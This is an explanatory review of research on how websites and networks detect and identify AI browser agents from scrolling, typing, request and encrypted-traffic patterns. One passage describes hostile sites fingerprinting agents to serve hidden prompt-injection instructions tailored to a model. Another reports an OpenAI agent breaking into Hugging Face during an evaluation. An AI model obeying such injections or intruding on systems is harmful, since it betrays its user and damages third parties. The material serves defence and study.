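Wang and colleagues found two patterns of scrolling, which they link to how an agent reads a page. In one, the agent works from the page's underlying structure, which lists every element, including those further down than the screen shows, so it can go directly to the button it needs. Skyvern and Manus showed this pattern most clearly. They moved the page in a single step that took no measurable time, and they often landed on the same positions from one run to the next.

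A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, so an agent that relies on screenshots has to scroll a little and take another one for the model to process. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent all scrolled in short bursts. Browser Use showed both patterns, which suggests that it combines the two ways of reading.

A site cannot reliably infer an agent's design from its scrolling, though a link between the two is plausible. *Whose Agent Are You?* describes Skyvern as working mainly from screenshots, supported by a list of the page's clickable elements. Yet Skyvern scrolls like an agent that reads the page's structure, because it uses Playwright's default command, which can bring an element into view in one step. Skyvern's scrolling therefore reflects how the harness carries out an action at least as much as how the model gets its information.

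Students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, and the duration of their scrolls varied more than any agent's. But the difference in distance was modest. Wang and colleagues report an effect size of 0.39, which means that a randomly chosen student value would exceed a randomly chosen agent value about 70% of the time. For the gaps between keystrokes, the effect size was 1.00, which means that the student value was practically always higher. ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and longer than the students, so a long scroll is not a sign of a person. Jumps in scroll position are not proof of an agent either, since a person can press Page Down or follow a link to another part of the page.

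### The timing of keys

Most of what a page can learn from typing comes from two measurements. Hold time, or hold latency, is how long a key stays down. Inter-key latency is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. The table gives the averages Wang and colleagues measured, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Visitor | How text was entered | Inter-key latency (ms) | Hold time (ms) |
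|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Keys, often overlapping | 120.43 (78.74) | 97.48 (27.13) |
| Manus | Keys | 1.39 (0.21) | 52.92 (0.53) |
| Browser Use | Keys | 5.31 (0.19) | 10.19 (0.90) |
| Skyvern | Keys for up to 20 characters, direct filling for the rest | 9.52 (0.81) | 11.33 (0.56) |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct filling, or keys when told to type | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.94 (0.24) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | None | 66.58 (34.46), for the shortcut |
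| Comet | Pasting | None | 2.97 (1.66), for a shortcut on Windows |
| Atlas | Pasting | None | None |

The students' two averages add up to about 218 milliseconds per character, or roughly 55 words a minute. That is close to the average of 52 words a minute in a study of 168,000 people cited in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026). By the same calculation, Manus types at about 220 words a minute and Browser Use at more than 700.

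Regularity may be an even stronger clue than speed. The gaps between a student's keystrokes varied by tens of milliseconds, while those of every agent that typed varied by less than one millisecond. People often press the next key before releasing the last, which produces two keydowns in a row and then two keyups. The agents released each key before pressing another. The classifier worked without a feature for this overlap.

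Corrections are much less useful for telling agents from people, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did. Manus pressed it before filling in a box, probably to clear the box. Skyvern repeatedly typed something, deleted it all and typed a reworded version. The researchers suggest that it was trying out several answers from its model.

The timings also depend on more than the agent's own code. Browser Use is open source, so Wang and colleagues could check its settings. The code waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each one for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded waits of 5.31 milliseconds and holds of 10.19. The researchers think the browser fell behind and then processed several waiting events in a burst. If so, the same version of Browser Use could have a somewhat different fingerprint on a faster or slower computer. This would matter little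 for telling agents from people, whose timings are very different, but it could make two agents with similar timings harder to tell apart.

### Text that appears without typing

Several agents left few or no keystrokes to time. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent used the Ctrl+V shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. This mismatch is like the contradictions in browser fingerprints, except that one of the two values comes from behaviour. On a Mac, Atlas and Comet triggered the paste event directly, without a shortcut.

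Claude for Chrome normally filled a box by changing its contents, which left only a change event. Skyvern inserted most of a long text directly and typed only the last 20 characters. In the tests for *Whose Agent Are You?*, text from Skyvern arrived with no keydown events.

One simple check compares the number of keystrokes with the length of the finished text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends it to researchers who want to know whether people are answering their online surveys. If someone submits a 300-character forum post after only 20 keystrokes, they didn't type it all. They may still be a person rather than an agent, because people also paste text from emails and notes, dictate it, and let password managers fill in forms.

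*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that human survey respondents suspected of using a language model switched browser tabs significantly more often than others did. Pasting an answer from a chatbot usually means leaving the survey page to fetch it. Still, the study concludes that tab switching is not a reliable indicator on its own. A paste or a tab switch suggests that some of the text came from elsewhere, but in a survey, a person may well have fetched it.

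The most important feature in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was whether a session included a paste event. This may be less useful on a real booking site, because customers may copy a passport number or a discount code from another window, while students in an experiment have little reason to paste.

The user's instructions can also change how an agent enters text. The forum task told the agents to type their reply rather than paste it. Only Claude for Chrome changed its method, switching from direct filling to keystrokes less than a millisecond apart, which is a different behavioural fingerprint.

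### An unfamiliar task

The near-perfect scores came from a classifier trained on all three tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, it was much worse at detecting agents from their behaviour.

| Task left out of training | F1 score from behaviour | F1 score from behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |
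| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |

The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the tasks. The flight-booking form has date pickers, drop-down menus and many small text boxes, so it produces different numbers of events than a shop search does, no matter who fills it in. The forum task was the only one in which Claude for Chrome used keystrokes, so a classifier trained on the other two tasks had no examples of the agent's keystrokes.

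These scores cover all eight classes, so they do not show which mistakes the classifier made. An airline that only wants to know whether a visitor is an agent would care little if it mixed up Comet and Atlas, but a great deal if it labelled students as agents. The large gap between human and machine typing gives some reason to hope that it mixed up agents with each other, but the published figures are not detailed enough to confirm this.

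Adding browser features kept the score above 0.93 on every new task. A computer's screen size and fonts stay the same whether it is used to book a flight or write on a forum. But the agents ran on the same test machines throughout the experiment, and the students generally used their own computers, so the classifier could recognise machines from its training data. Browser features would probably help less on a real site, where Claude for Chrome would be running on thousands of laptops that were not in that data.

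*Whose Agent Are You?* reports 100% accuracy from behaviour alone for six agents and 30 people, but every visitor was told to visit the same seven pages in the same order. Its score is therefore comparable to the 0.999 that Wang and colleagues got on familiar tasks, not to their results on new ones.

This weakness matters less to a single site than to a company that sells one detector to thousands of sites. An airline can collect examples on its own booking form and train a classifier on them, though it would need to repeat the work after a redesign. The seller has a much harder job, because most of its customers' pages will effectively be new tasks for the detector.

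### How long a site has to watch

A site that wants to refuse or restrict an agent has to decide before the visit is over. Wang and colleagues gave their classifier the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then the first 10, and so on up to 180, counting from the visitor's first recorded action. The score kept improving for about three minutes when the classifier used behaviour alone, but levelled off after about one minute when it also used browser features.

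Detection from behaviour alone scored best at about the time an agent would typically have completed the booking. That is soon enough to count visits or bill the operator, but often too late to stop an agent submitting a form. Deciding after a minute is more practical, since the site could do so before the payment page. *Whose Agent Are You?* found a similar pattern, in which connection details and headers worked better than behaviour over the first few requests, and behaviour became more useful as actions accumulated.

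Some visits will never produce enough evidence. An agent that opens one article, reads it through the page's structure and leaves may not click, scroll or type. All three tasks in the experiment required the visitor to interact with the site, which made them well suited to behavioural detection. The method will be much less useful to publishers who want to know whether software is reading their articles than to shops and airlines.

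### Using keystrokes alone

Sometimes a detector has only typing to examine. In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) studied malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. They asked whether key hold times and the gaps between keystrokes can distinguish human from machine typing, even when the detector has no earlier data on the person. This question is closely related to detecting AI agents, though they did not test any.

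The study used 12 timing generators to make artificial counterparts to 18,816 recorded human typing sessions. Each counterpart had the same keys in the same order as a human session, and only the timing differed, so a detector could not succeed by noticing that people and machines type different things. The detector also received no information about which keys were pressed, so a company could use one like it without storing what its employees write, including their passwords.

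Lotto and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine sequence a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. After 70 keystrokes, a detector based on decision trees scored above 0.9 against each of the 12 generators when it had been trained on that generator. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 70 keystrokes and changed little after 100.

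At the speeds that Wang and colleagues measured, a student would take about 15 seconds to make 70 keystrokes, and Manus less than four. But a form may not require that many at once. The two cities in the flight-booking task, "San Francisco" and "New York", have 21 characters between them, so a detector that needs 70 keystrokes would have to wait until the traveller's details were typed in.

Detectors performed less consistently against generators that were missing from their training data. Some of what they learned carried over well to similar generators but hardly at all to different ones. A detector trained on a mixture of four generators scored above 0.9 against nine of the 12 and 0.89 against another, but only about 0.71 against the remaining two, one of which had been part of the mixture. The more sophisticated generators were not consistently harder to detect than the simple ones. A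 detector's high score against one kind of artificial typing is therefore a poor guide to its score against another.

Lotto and colleagues ran the experiment entirely offline. They did not send the artificial keystrokes through a real USB device and operating system, which could alter the timings, as the browser seems to have done with Browser Use. They also did not measure how often the detector would raise false alarms among people going about their work.

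Such a detector would probably catch the agents that Wang and colleagues tested easily, because their typing was so regular. But software can imitate human timing, so human-like typing is weaker evidence of a person than machine-like typing is of a machine.

### Who composed the text?

An airline only needs to know what is operating its form. A forum, a university or a survey company may also want to know who composed the text, and timing is a much poorer guide to that.

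The input a page records may not show who wrote the text. If somebody wrote a comment and asked Claude for Chrome to post it, the page would record machine input, although a person wrote every word. A student who retyped a chatbot's essay from a second screen would produce a human typing rhythm. Condrey reports from earlier work that basic key timing contains no information about where copied text came from.

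Researchers have also looked for signs that a person is thinking while typing. Writers stop to plan, type in bursts and go back to revise. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Crossley and colleagues distinguished original essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. Transcribers typed in long runs, paused briefly and revised little.

Condrey proposes a measure of whether a typist slows down before difficult passages. Each word or word fragment i gets a complexity score, cᵢ, for example one based on how surprising it is after the words before it. The pause before it is τᵢ. The measure, called the Cognitive Load Correlation, is the Spearman rank correlation between the two:

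CLC = ρ(c, τ)

The correlation between pause length and text complexity is 1 if the longest pause comes before the most complex piece of text, the second longest before the second most complex, and so on. It is 0 if the pauses have no relation to complexity. Condrey puts it at 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing text and below 0.15 for people transcribing it. Because the measure compares a typist's pauses with one another, typing slowly does not by itself make someone appear to be composing.

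In practice the separation is only partial. Condrey combined a version of this measure with six other timing features and tested the result on essays by 4,971 writers. The AUC was 0.83, so it would wrongly rank about one in six pairs of genuine and non-genuine samples. The test included deliberately forged timing, which Condrey writes was considerably harder to detect than simple copying. This may help explain why the result is so much weaker than the 99% in the earlier study.

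Some people would also get wrong results more often than others. Condrey lists people who hunt for each key or write in a second language, children, older people and people with motor impairments, all of whom may pause for reasons unrelated to composing. Someone who dictates a first draft produces no keystrokes while composing it. The writers in the test were mostly university-educated adults using desktop keyboards, so the score of 0.83 may not hold for these groups.

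Even a perfect test of keystroke timing would show only whether someone composed the text while typing it. A student copying their own handwritten draft would look much the same as one copying a chatbot's answer.

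## Can a website tell which product or model is behind an agent?

Once the airline has decided that a visitor is an agent, it may want to know which one. It might have a contract with the company behind one assistant, or want to block another that has made faulty bookings. It can't rely on either agent to identify itself accurately, so it needs another way to tell them apart.

### Different rules for different agents

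In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI agent, from shopping on its site, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon relied on its conditions of use because Muse had no user-agent name that a robots.txt rule could list.

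Few sites currently distinguish between products. Of the 4,705 sites that Chen and colleagues tested, 1,522 refused at least one of eight AI names, and nearly half of those refused all eight. Another 350 refused only the crawlers that collect training data, and 16 refused only the fetchers that open pages at a user's request.

If an agent floods an airline's booking system with requests, the airline wants to reach whoever is running it, and a product name isn't enough for that. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single party holds the necessary evidence. The site has a record of the requests, but not of the account behind them. The model's provider knows the account and can log the text that passes through the model, but doesn't see what the agent does on other companies' systems.

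In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in the evaluation that had led to it. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that the agent was OpenAI's, and the connection became clear only when the two companies put their findings together.

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, plant a marker where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference number in a support message. The provider then searches a short stretch of its logs for the number and finds the account. Because an operator could rewrite incoming text to destroy the number, the researchers also designed markers made of tone, topic or page layout, which are harder to remove without spoiling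 the agent's work. The scheme needs the provider's help and doesn't cover models that run on the operator's own machines. Recognising the product would still help, because the airline would then know which provider to ask first.

### How a hostile site could use the answer

Attribution can also help someone attack the agent. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that fingerprints its visitors and gives likely agents a different page containing hidden instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads during a task redirects its model. An agent asked to summarise a shop's latest products could follow the hidden instructions and still deliver the summary, so its user would notice nothing. Anyone who checked the page in an ordinary browser would get the harmless version.

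Knowing which model is behind an agent could make prompt injection more effective, because different injections work on different models. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that an attacker could pick from a collection of injections already known to work on that model. A site could also give an expensive model pages full of decoy problems, which lead it to produce long reasoning that the user pays for. If a site set a trap for only one model, an auditor who inspected the site with a different model would miss it.

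An attacker can tolerate a poor classifier because a wrong guess may waste only one injection. But a site owner who blames the wrong company for a flood of requests could end up in a legal dispute.

There is little sign so far that sites tailor what they show to AI agents. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to browsers. Three concerned technical documentation, and the fourth was a news publisher that gave AI visitors text sponsored by a bank. But the researchers varied the visitor's name, browser software and network, not how it clicked or scrolled, so they would have missed a site that chose what to show an agent based on its behaviour.

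### Six agents on seven pages

*Whose Agent Are You?* describes MARK, a system that identifies agents from the timing of their requests, the TLS connection, the HTTP headers and behaviour on the page. The researchers ran six agents 30 times each on a website they had built. Three were open-source harnesses, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The other three came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each ran one of its own company's models. The researchers also recorded 30 people and three conventional crawlers.

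The site's seven pages covered five scenarios that the researchers designed to bring out differences between agents. One was a quiz whose answer buttons had different labels in the page's code than on the screen. In another, the page took 1.5 to 3 seconds to confirm a click, which tested whether the visitor would wait. A third had a form on three different pages, one with a submit button that did not work. In a fourth, the visitor had to scroll through a panel to find a button that revealed more text.

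In the remaining scenario, a button was hidden until the pointer moved over the panel around it. A person exploring the panel with a mouse would probably uncover the button. For an agent working from screenshots, the button would not appear in the images unless the agent happened to move the pointer over the panel. An agent that reads the page's structure might find the button in the code without moving the pointer. A script on the page recorded whether the button appeared and whether the visitor clicked it.

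Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button. Both work from the page's structure, so the result fits the design of the test. But Skyvern, which also receives a list of clickable elements, did not click it, so failing to click the button doesn't prove that an agent relies on screenshots alone.

The researchers trained a classifier made of 200 randomised decision trees. They held out one run of each agent, trained it on the other 29, and repeated this until they had tested every run.

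| Evidence | Number of features | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 9 | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| TLS connection | 36 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| HTTP headers | 35 | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Behaviour | 108 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All four | 188 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two perfect scores leave out the crawlers.

Connection details and headers identified some agents well. Browsers send headers that give the purpose of each request, such as loading an image or following a link. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, these headers contained combinations that the researchers considered impossible in a real browser. AutoGen usually identified itself as Microsoft Edge in one header and as headless Chrome in another.

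The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent almost identical connection settings and headers, and the classifier identified none of the Gemini runs correctly from either the settings or the headers. The researchers suspect that the three share some infrastructure, but the agents may just have run in similar browsers.

The classifier could tell all six agents apart by their behaviour, but one reason may be specific to the test. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened. The researchers attribute this skipping to agents planning the whole task before they start. An airline would not have this clue, because it doesn't send its customers through a fixed list of seven pages.

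All 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the classifier could also have learned to recognise that laptop. To check for this, the researchers removed features that might reveal the machine or network. The F1 score then fell to 0.711 for TLS and 0.741 for headers, but stayed at 1.000 for behaviour. The researchers did not test any agent or version missing from the training data.

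With all the evidence combined, the F1 score passed 0.6 after three requests. The researchers suggest that a site could put an unimportant page in front of its protected content and identify visitors there. At an F1 score of 0.6, the site would misidentify many visitors, so it would do better to send suspected agents to a further check than to turn them away.

AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran the same model, so MARK must have told them apart by their harnesses or the setups they ran in. The other three agents differed in both model and harness, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to their fingerprints.

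### Fourteen models in one harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the harness fixed and changed the model. They used Midscene.js, an open-source harness that gives the model only screenshots, with 14 models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks from two sets of Wikipedia research questions (2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES) and two sets of Amazon shopping requests (WebShop and DeepShop). The researchers added a script to each page in the agent's browser to record what the site's own script could have recorded.

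They define the interaction trace of a visit as

τ = {(sₜ, uₜ, Δtₜ)}, for t = 1, …, T

Here sₜ is the screenshot that the model receives at step t, uₜ is the action it chooses, Δtₜ is the time between consecutive actions, and T is the number of steps. A website has no access to the screenshots, so the classifier f uses only the actions and times. It returns the likeliest model, m̂, from a fixed list M:

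m̂ = f(τ), where m̂ ∈ M

The researchers summarised each trace with 41 features. On 2WikiMultiHop, the most informative were how much the gaps between events varied, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. Some models take longer to reply than others, which would explain why timing was informative. The classifier also used where the agent clicked, how many of its clicks were on links and how often it pressed keys such as Enter instead of typing characters. These features mattered more when the researchers added random delays.

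The table gives F1 scores for five of the models and the average for all 14. Guessing would score about 0.07.

| Model | 2WikiMultiHop | FRAMES | WebShop | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
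| Average of all 14 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The paper's headline figure of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHop. An average of about 0.75 is still impressive for 14 models that all use the same browser and harness, but too low to support an accusation against any one provider.

The classifier relied on more than differences in the models' ability. Across all 14 models, there was no significant correlation between accuracy and how identifiable a model was. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly, while UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained to operate screens, answered 3%. But UI-TARS-1.5 was much easier to identify on those questions, with an F1 score of 0.90 compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6.

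Some of the timing might come from the computers that run a model. The researchers tested this by running three open models with two server programs. A classifier trained on one program scored 0.84 on the other, and 0.83 when the two were swapped. They did not vary the hardware or its location, so moving a model to faster chips might still change its fingerprint.

The classifier needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 score was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The experiment assumes the site has already identified its visitor as an agent. The classifier had no label for people, so it would have assigned any human visitor to one of the 14 models.

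### Other tasks and unknown models

A model's fingerprint changes with its task. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested it on the other, it averaged only 0.41 or 0.50, depending on which set it trained on. For Qwen3.5-27B on FRAMES, the classifier's F1 score was 0.97 after training on FRAMES and 0.02 after training only on 2WikiMultiHop. Training on both sets raised the averages to 0.81 and 0.77. When the classifier trained on one website and was tested on another, the scores between Wikipedia and Amazon were 0.30 and 0.26. The airline could train a classifier on its own site, but the training data would have to cover the range of tasks customers give agents there.

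The user's instructions also affect how well a classifier can identify the model. In a test with four models on WebShop, the researchers told the agents to follow a fixed procedure, starting with one search and opening the results in order. The score of a classifier trained on the original instructions fell from 0.92 to 0.44. After training on both kinds of instruction, it scored about 0.9 on each.

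In all these tests, the correct product or model was among the options the classifier could choose from. A real site can't count on that, because new models come out too often. None of the models used in *Whose Agent Are You?* are among the 14 that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested, even though the two studies date from the same year.

Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data to test whether the classifier could at least recognise that a model was new. They measured this by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was above 0.6 for most models and highest, at 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop. At 0.6, a classifier comparing a session from the new model with one from a known model would still rate the new model's session as more familiar about four times in ten.

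Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, but when it was left out of training, it scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four task sets. In those cases, the classifier rated its sessions as at least as familiar as those of the models it had trained on. A high closed-set score therefore doesn't show whether a site would notice that a model is new. The researchers suggest that a site could respond to an unfamiliar trace by collecting examples of the new model, but with Seed-2.0-Lite, the site would often have attributed the visits to another model and had no reason to start collecting.

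### The same model in another harness

The most revealing test ran six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text and code as well as screenshots. The table shows the average F1 scores. Random guessing among the six models would score about 0.17.

| Task | Harness in the training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.10 |
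| 2WikiMultiHop | Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | Both | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| WebShop | Midscene.js | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| WebShop | Browser Use | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| WebShop | Both | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A classifier trained to recognise GPT-5.4 in Midscene.js was practically useless when GPT-5.4 ran in Browser Use. The classifier had learned how a particular model behaves in a particular harness. The harness determines which actions are available, what information the model receives about the page and how each action reaches the browser. The model chooses among those actions, and models differ in how long they take to choose.

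Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81, so a site can cover several harnesses if it has examples from each. The researchers did not test whether a classifier trained on two harnesses would work on a third. If it doesn't, a site would need examples of 98 combinations to recognise 14 models in seven harnesses, collected on its own pages and across a realistic range of tasks. Retraining the classifier took about three seconds, but the researchers spent about three days collecting their main set of traces and $2,890 on the models they reached through other companies' services.

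A site can recognise a product more easily than a model, because the company that sells an agent usually controls its harness. *Whose Agent Are You?* and Wang and colleagues both separated products almost perfectly under laboratory conditions. But knowing the product may not identify the model. Fayolle and colleagues, for example, ran Claude for Chrome with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A rule against Claude for Chrome would be much easier to enforce than a rule against Opus 4.5, which can run in many harnesses.

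Questioning an agent directly has so far faced the same restriction. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) asked agents to copy awkward strings, including one with an invisible character, exactly into a tool call. Models split text into pieces differently, and some garbled the strings, which made the tool return an error. The study then recorded how each agent tried to repair the mistake. Llama-3-8B often cut the text short and failed again, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often corrected the formatting.

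With 50 strings per test, the method identified the right model 96% of the time, even though the researchers had told the other models to claim to be GPT-4o. The test covered only six older models, and the harness, tools and error messages stayed the same throughout. The tester also has to observe the agent's tool calls and failed attempts, which an ordinary website can't do. The owner of a decoy server could more easily try something similar, because an attacking agent has to send its commands there.

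## What does encrypted network traffic reveal about agents?

The airline sees only what reaches its own site. If an agent runs on the traveller's laptop, it also exchanges data with its model's provider after almost every step, and this traffic crosses whatever network the laptop is using. The network's operator, which may be the traveller's employer, a hotel or an internet provider, can't read the encrypted messages, but it can record the time, size and direction of each packet (a small chunk of data).

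### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption does not hide the addresses at either end, because routers need them to deliver the packets, and it barely disguises a message's length. For modern TLS, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + C

where C is a small constant.

Language models leak more this way than most web services because many send each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as it is ready. The user receives the reply as many small messages, whose sizes depend on the words and whose spacing depends partly on how fast the model works. According to Canale and Soulis, Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of such messages to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

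Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) reports similar differences in live traffic from internet providers. The median connection to an AI model lasted 1.29 seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds for an ordinary web transaction, and carried data at about a tenth of the speed. About 9% of AI connections sent more data than they received, compared with 0.5% of ordinary web transactions, because prompts often include a lot of context.

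### An agent's cycle as a series of packets

The table shows how the start of the flight booking might look from the laptop's network. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Time (s) | Direction | Other end | Data | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Out | Model provider | 40 kB | The harness sends its instructions, the list of tools and the traveller's request |
| 1.5–2.1 | In | Model provider | 6 kB in 35 small packets | The model's reply arrives, with a call to open the airline's site |
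| 2.2 | Out | Airline | 2 kB | The browser requests the page |
| 2.3–3.0 | In | Airline | 1,800 kB | The page downloads |
| 3.2 | Out | Model provider | 95 kB | The harness sends the conversation so far and a description of the page |
| 4.8–5.2 | In | Model provider | 4 kB in 25 small packets | The reply arrives, with a call to type the destination |
| 5.6 | Out | Model provider | 120 kB | The harness sends everything again, with the updated page |

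An observer on the network can see every column of the table except the last. Each row is a burst, a run of consecutive packets in one direction. Each agent cycle starts with a large upload to the provider, followed by a pause while the model works, a trickle of small packets and, if the tool needs the internet, an exchange with another site. The uploads grow because this harness resends the whole conversation each time. A person with a chatbot open in one tab and the airline's site in another would also alternate between the two, but usually more slowly and with much smaller uploads.

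An agent's encrypted traffic varies with the tool it uses. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from the coding agent Claude Code while it used a DeepSeek model. When Claude Code searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model's provider, because the provider ran the search. When it fetched a page, the computer running it looked up the site's address and downloaded the page directly. An observer could therefore tell which site the agent had fetched from, but not which sites its search had covered.

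### Fifty agents on one platform

If the agent runs in the cloud, the user's network carries only the traffic between the agent and the user's browser. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (October 2025) tests whether that traffic is enough to identify the agent. Its system, AgentPrint, is designed for an observer who records packets without altering them, such as someone on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a state censor.

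The researchers used GPTs, specialised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can create by adding instructions, files and tools. They chose 50 of the most popular, leaving out those that used no tools and so behaved much like plain ChatGPT. They prepared 150 prompts for each, partly by asking the GPT what its users might request. A scripted browser then submitted the prompts from three machines in Singapore while another program recorded the traffic. After discarding short text-only conversations, they had 7,311 recordings left.

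AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time. For each slice j and direction d, it calculates

N(d, j) = the number of packets

B(d, j) = the total size of those packets

Each recording yields 7,200 numbers across the two directions of traffic, and a neural network uses them to identify the GPT. The packet counts mainly reflect the order and timing of the agent's steps, while the sizes reflect what it sends back. For example, a GPT that makes pictures might send a short description, pause and then send a large image.

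The table gives the F1 scores.

| Traffic recorded | Only the 50 GPTs | With unfamiliar GPTs added |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to ChatGPT only | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All connections during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The additional connections helped because some GPTs link to distinctive outside sites. When a reply contained a link, the scripted browser followed it half the time, so the benefit in real use would depend on how often people click.

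These are good scores for 50 agents on one platform, but the prompts probably made the task easier. The researchers wrote them to trigger each GPT's special functions, whereas real users also ask specialised GPTs things that plain ChatGPT could answer. The classifier most often confused the GPTs that mostly produced ordinary text.

### Ten models and teams of agents

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (September 2026) published a much larger collection. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. Their classifier identified the model with a balanced accuracy (average recall across the ten models) of 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

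Bursts carried most of the information. In a smaller test with one recording per model and prompt, the classifier scored 95.7% with all 168 features, 94.2% with only those describing bursts, and 30.2% with only the total amount of data and its direction.

The ten models were fairly small open ones from Hugging Face, not commercial models such as GPT or Claude, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The fingerprints seem to come partly from the software that delivers the replies. The smallest burst in a reply was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten. The researchers think this may reflect fixed records that the server adds to the stream. If so, a provider could change the fingerprint without changing the model.

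Accuracy in identifying the model fell slightly as the number of candidates grew, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with 20. Adding extra instructions before and after each prompt had a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original prompts from 93.2% to 69.5%. An agent's harness also surrounds the user's request with its own instructions, so a classifier trained on simple questions might do similarly badly on agents.

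The study also covered 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on one of ten kinds of task, such as fixing software, analysing contracts or answering medical questions. The observer could record traffic between the agents and their model, but not messages between agents. With all of that traffic, the classifier identified the kind of task with about 86% balanced accuracy, and 90.7% in its best configuration. The table shows the results when the observer saw only part of the team.

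| Agents visible to the observer | Agents contact one another directly | A central planner coordinates them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four | 84.3% | 85.9% |

Even one agent's traffic revealed a lot about the team's task, but the result depended heavily on how the team was organised. A classifier scored 83% when tested on the arrangement it had trained on and 52% on the other. As with the website fingerprints, the software around the model shapes much of the traffic pattern. Every agent used the same small Llama model on the researchers' own server, and the traffic never left that machine, so the recordings lack the delays of a real network.

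### Finding an agent in mixed traffic

An employer looking for unapproved agents first has to distinguish their traffic from everything else on the network. AgentPrint does not attempt this. It assumes that the observer knows when a conversation starts and that the user talks to only one agent at a time. Even the unfamiliar clients in its open-set test were other GPTs. Pouryousef and colleagues likewise gave their classifier traffic recordings already cut into separate interactions, all involving language models.

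An office laptop may be running a video call, syncing files and loading web pages while an agent works. A classifier trained only on agent traffic will label any of this traffic with the name of an agent. AgentPrint's F1 score of 0.866 therefore doesn't measure how often it would mistake a video call for an agent.

Li and colleagues studied a setting closer to the employer's. They recorded traffic from 3,114 agent runs on the user's side of the connection, covering 20 tasks in five scenarios, and tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods. The methods identified the scenario correctly between 43% and 73% of the time. They most often confused assessing scientific evidence with answering general questions, which both involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

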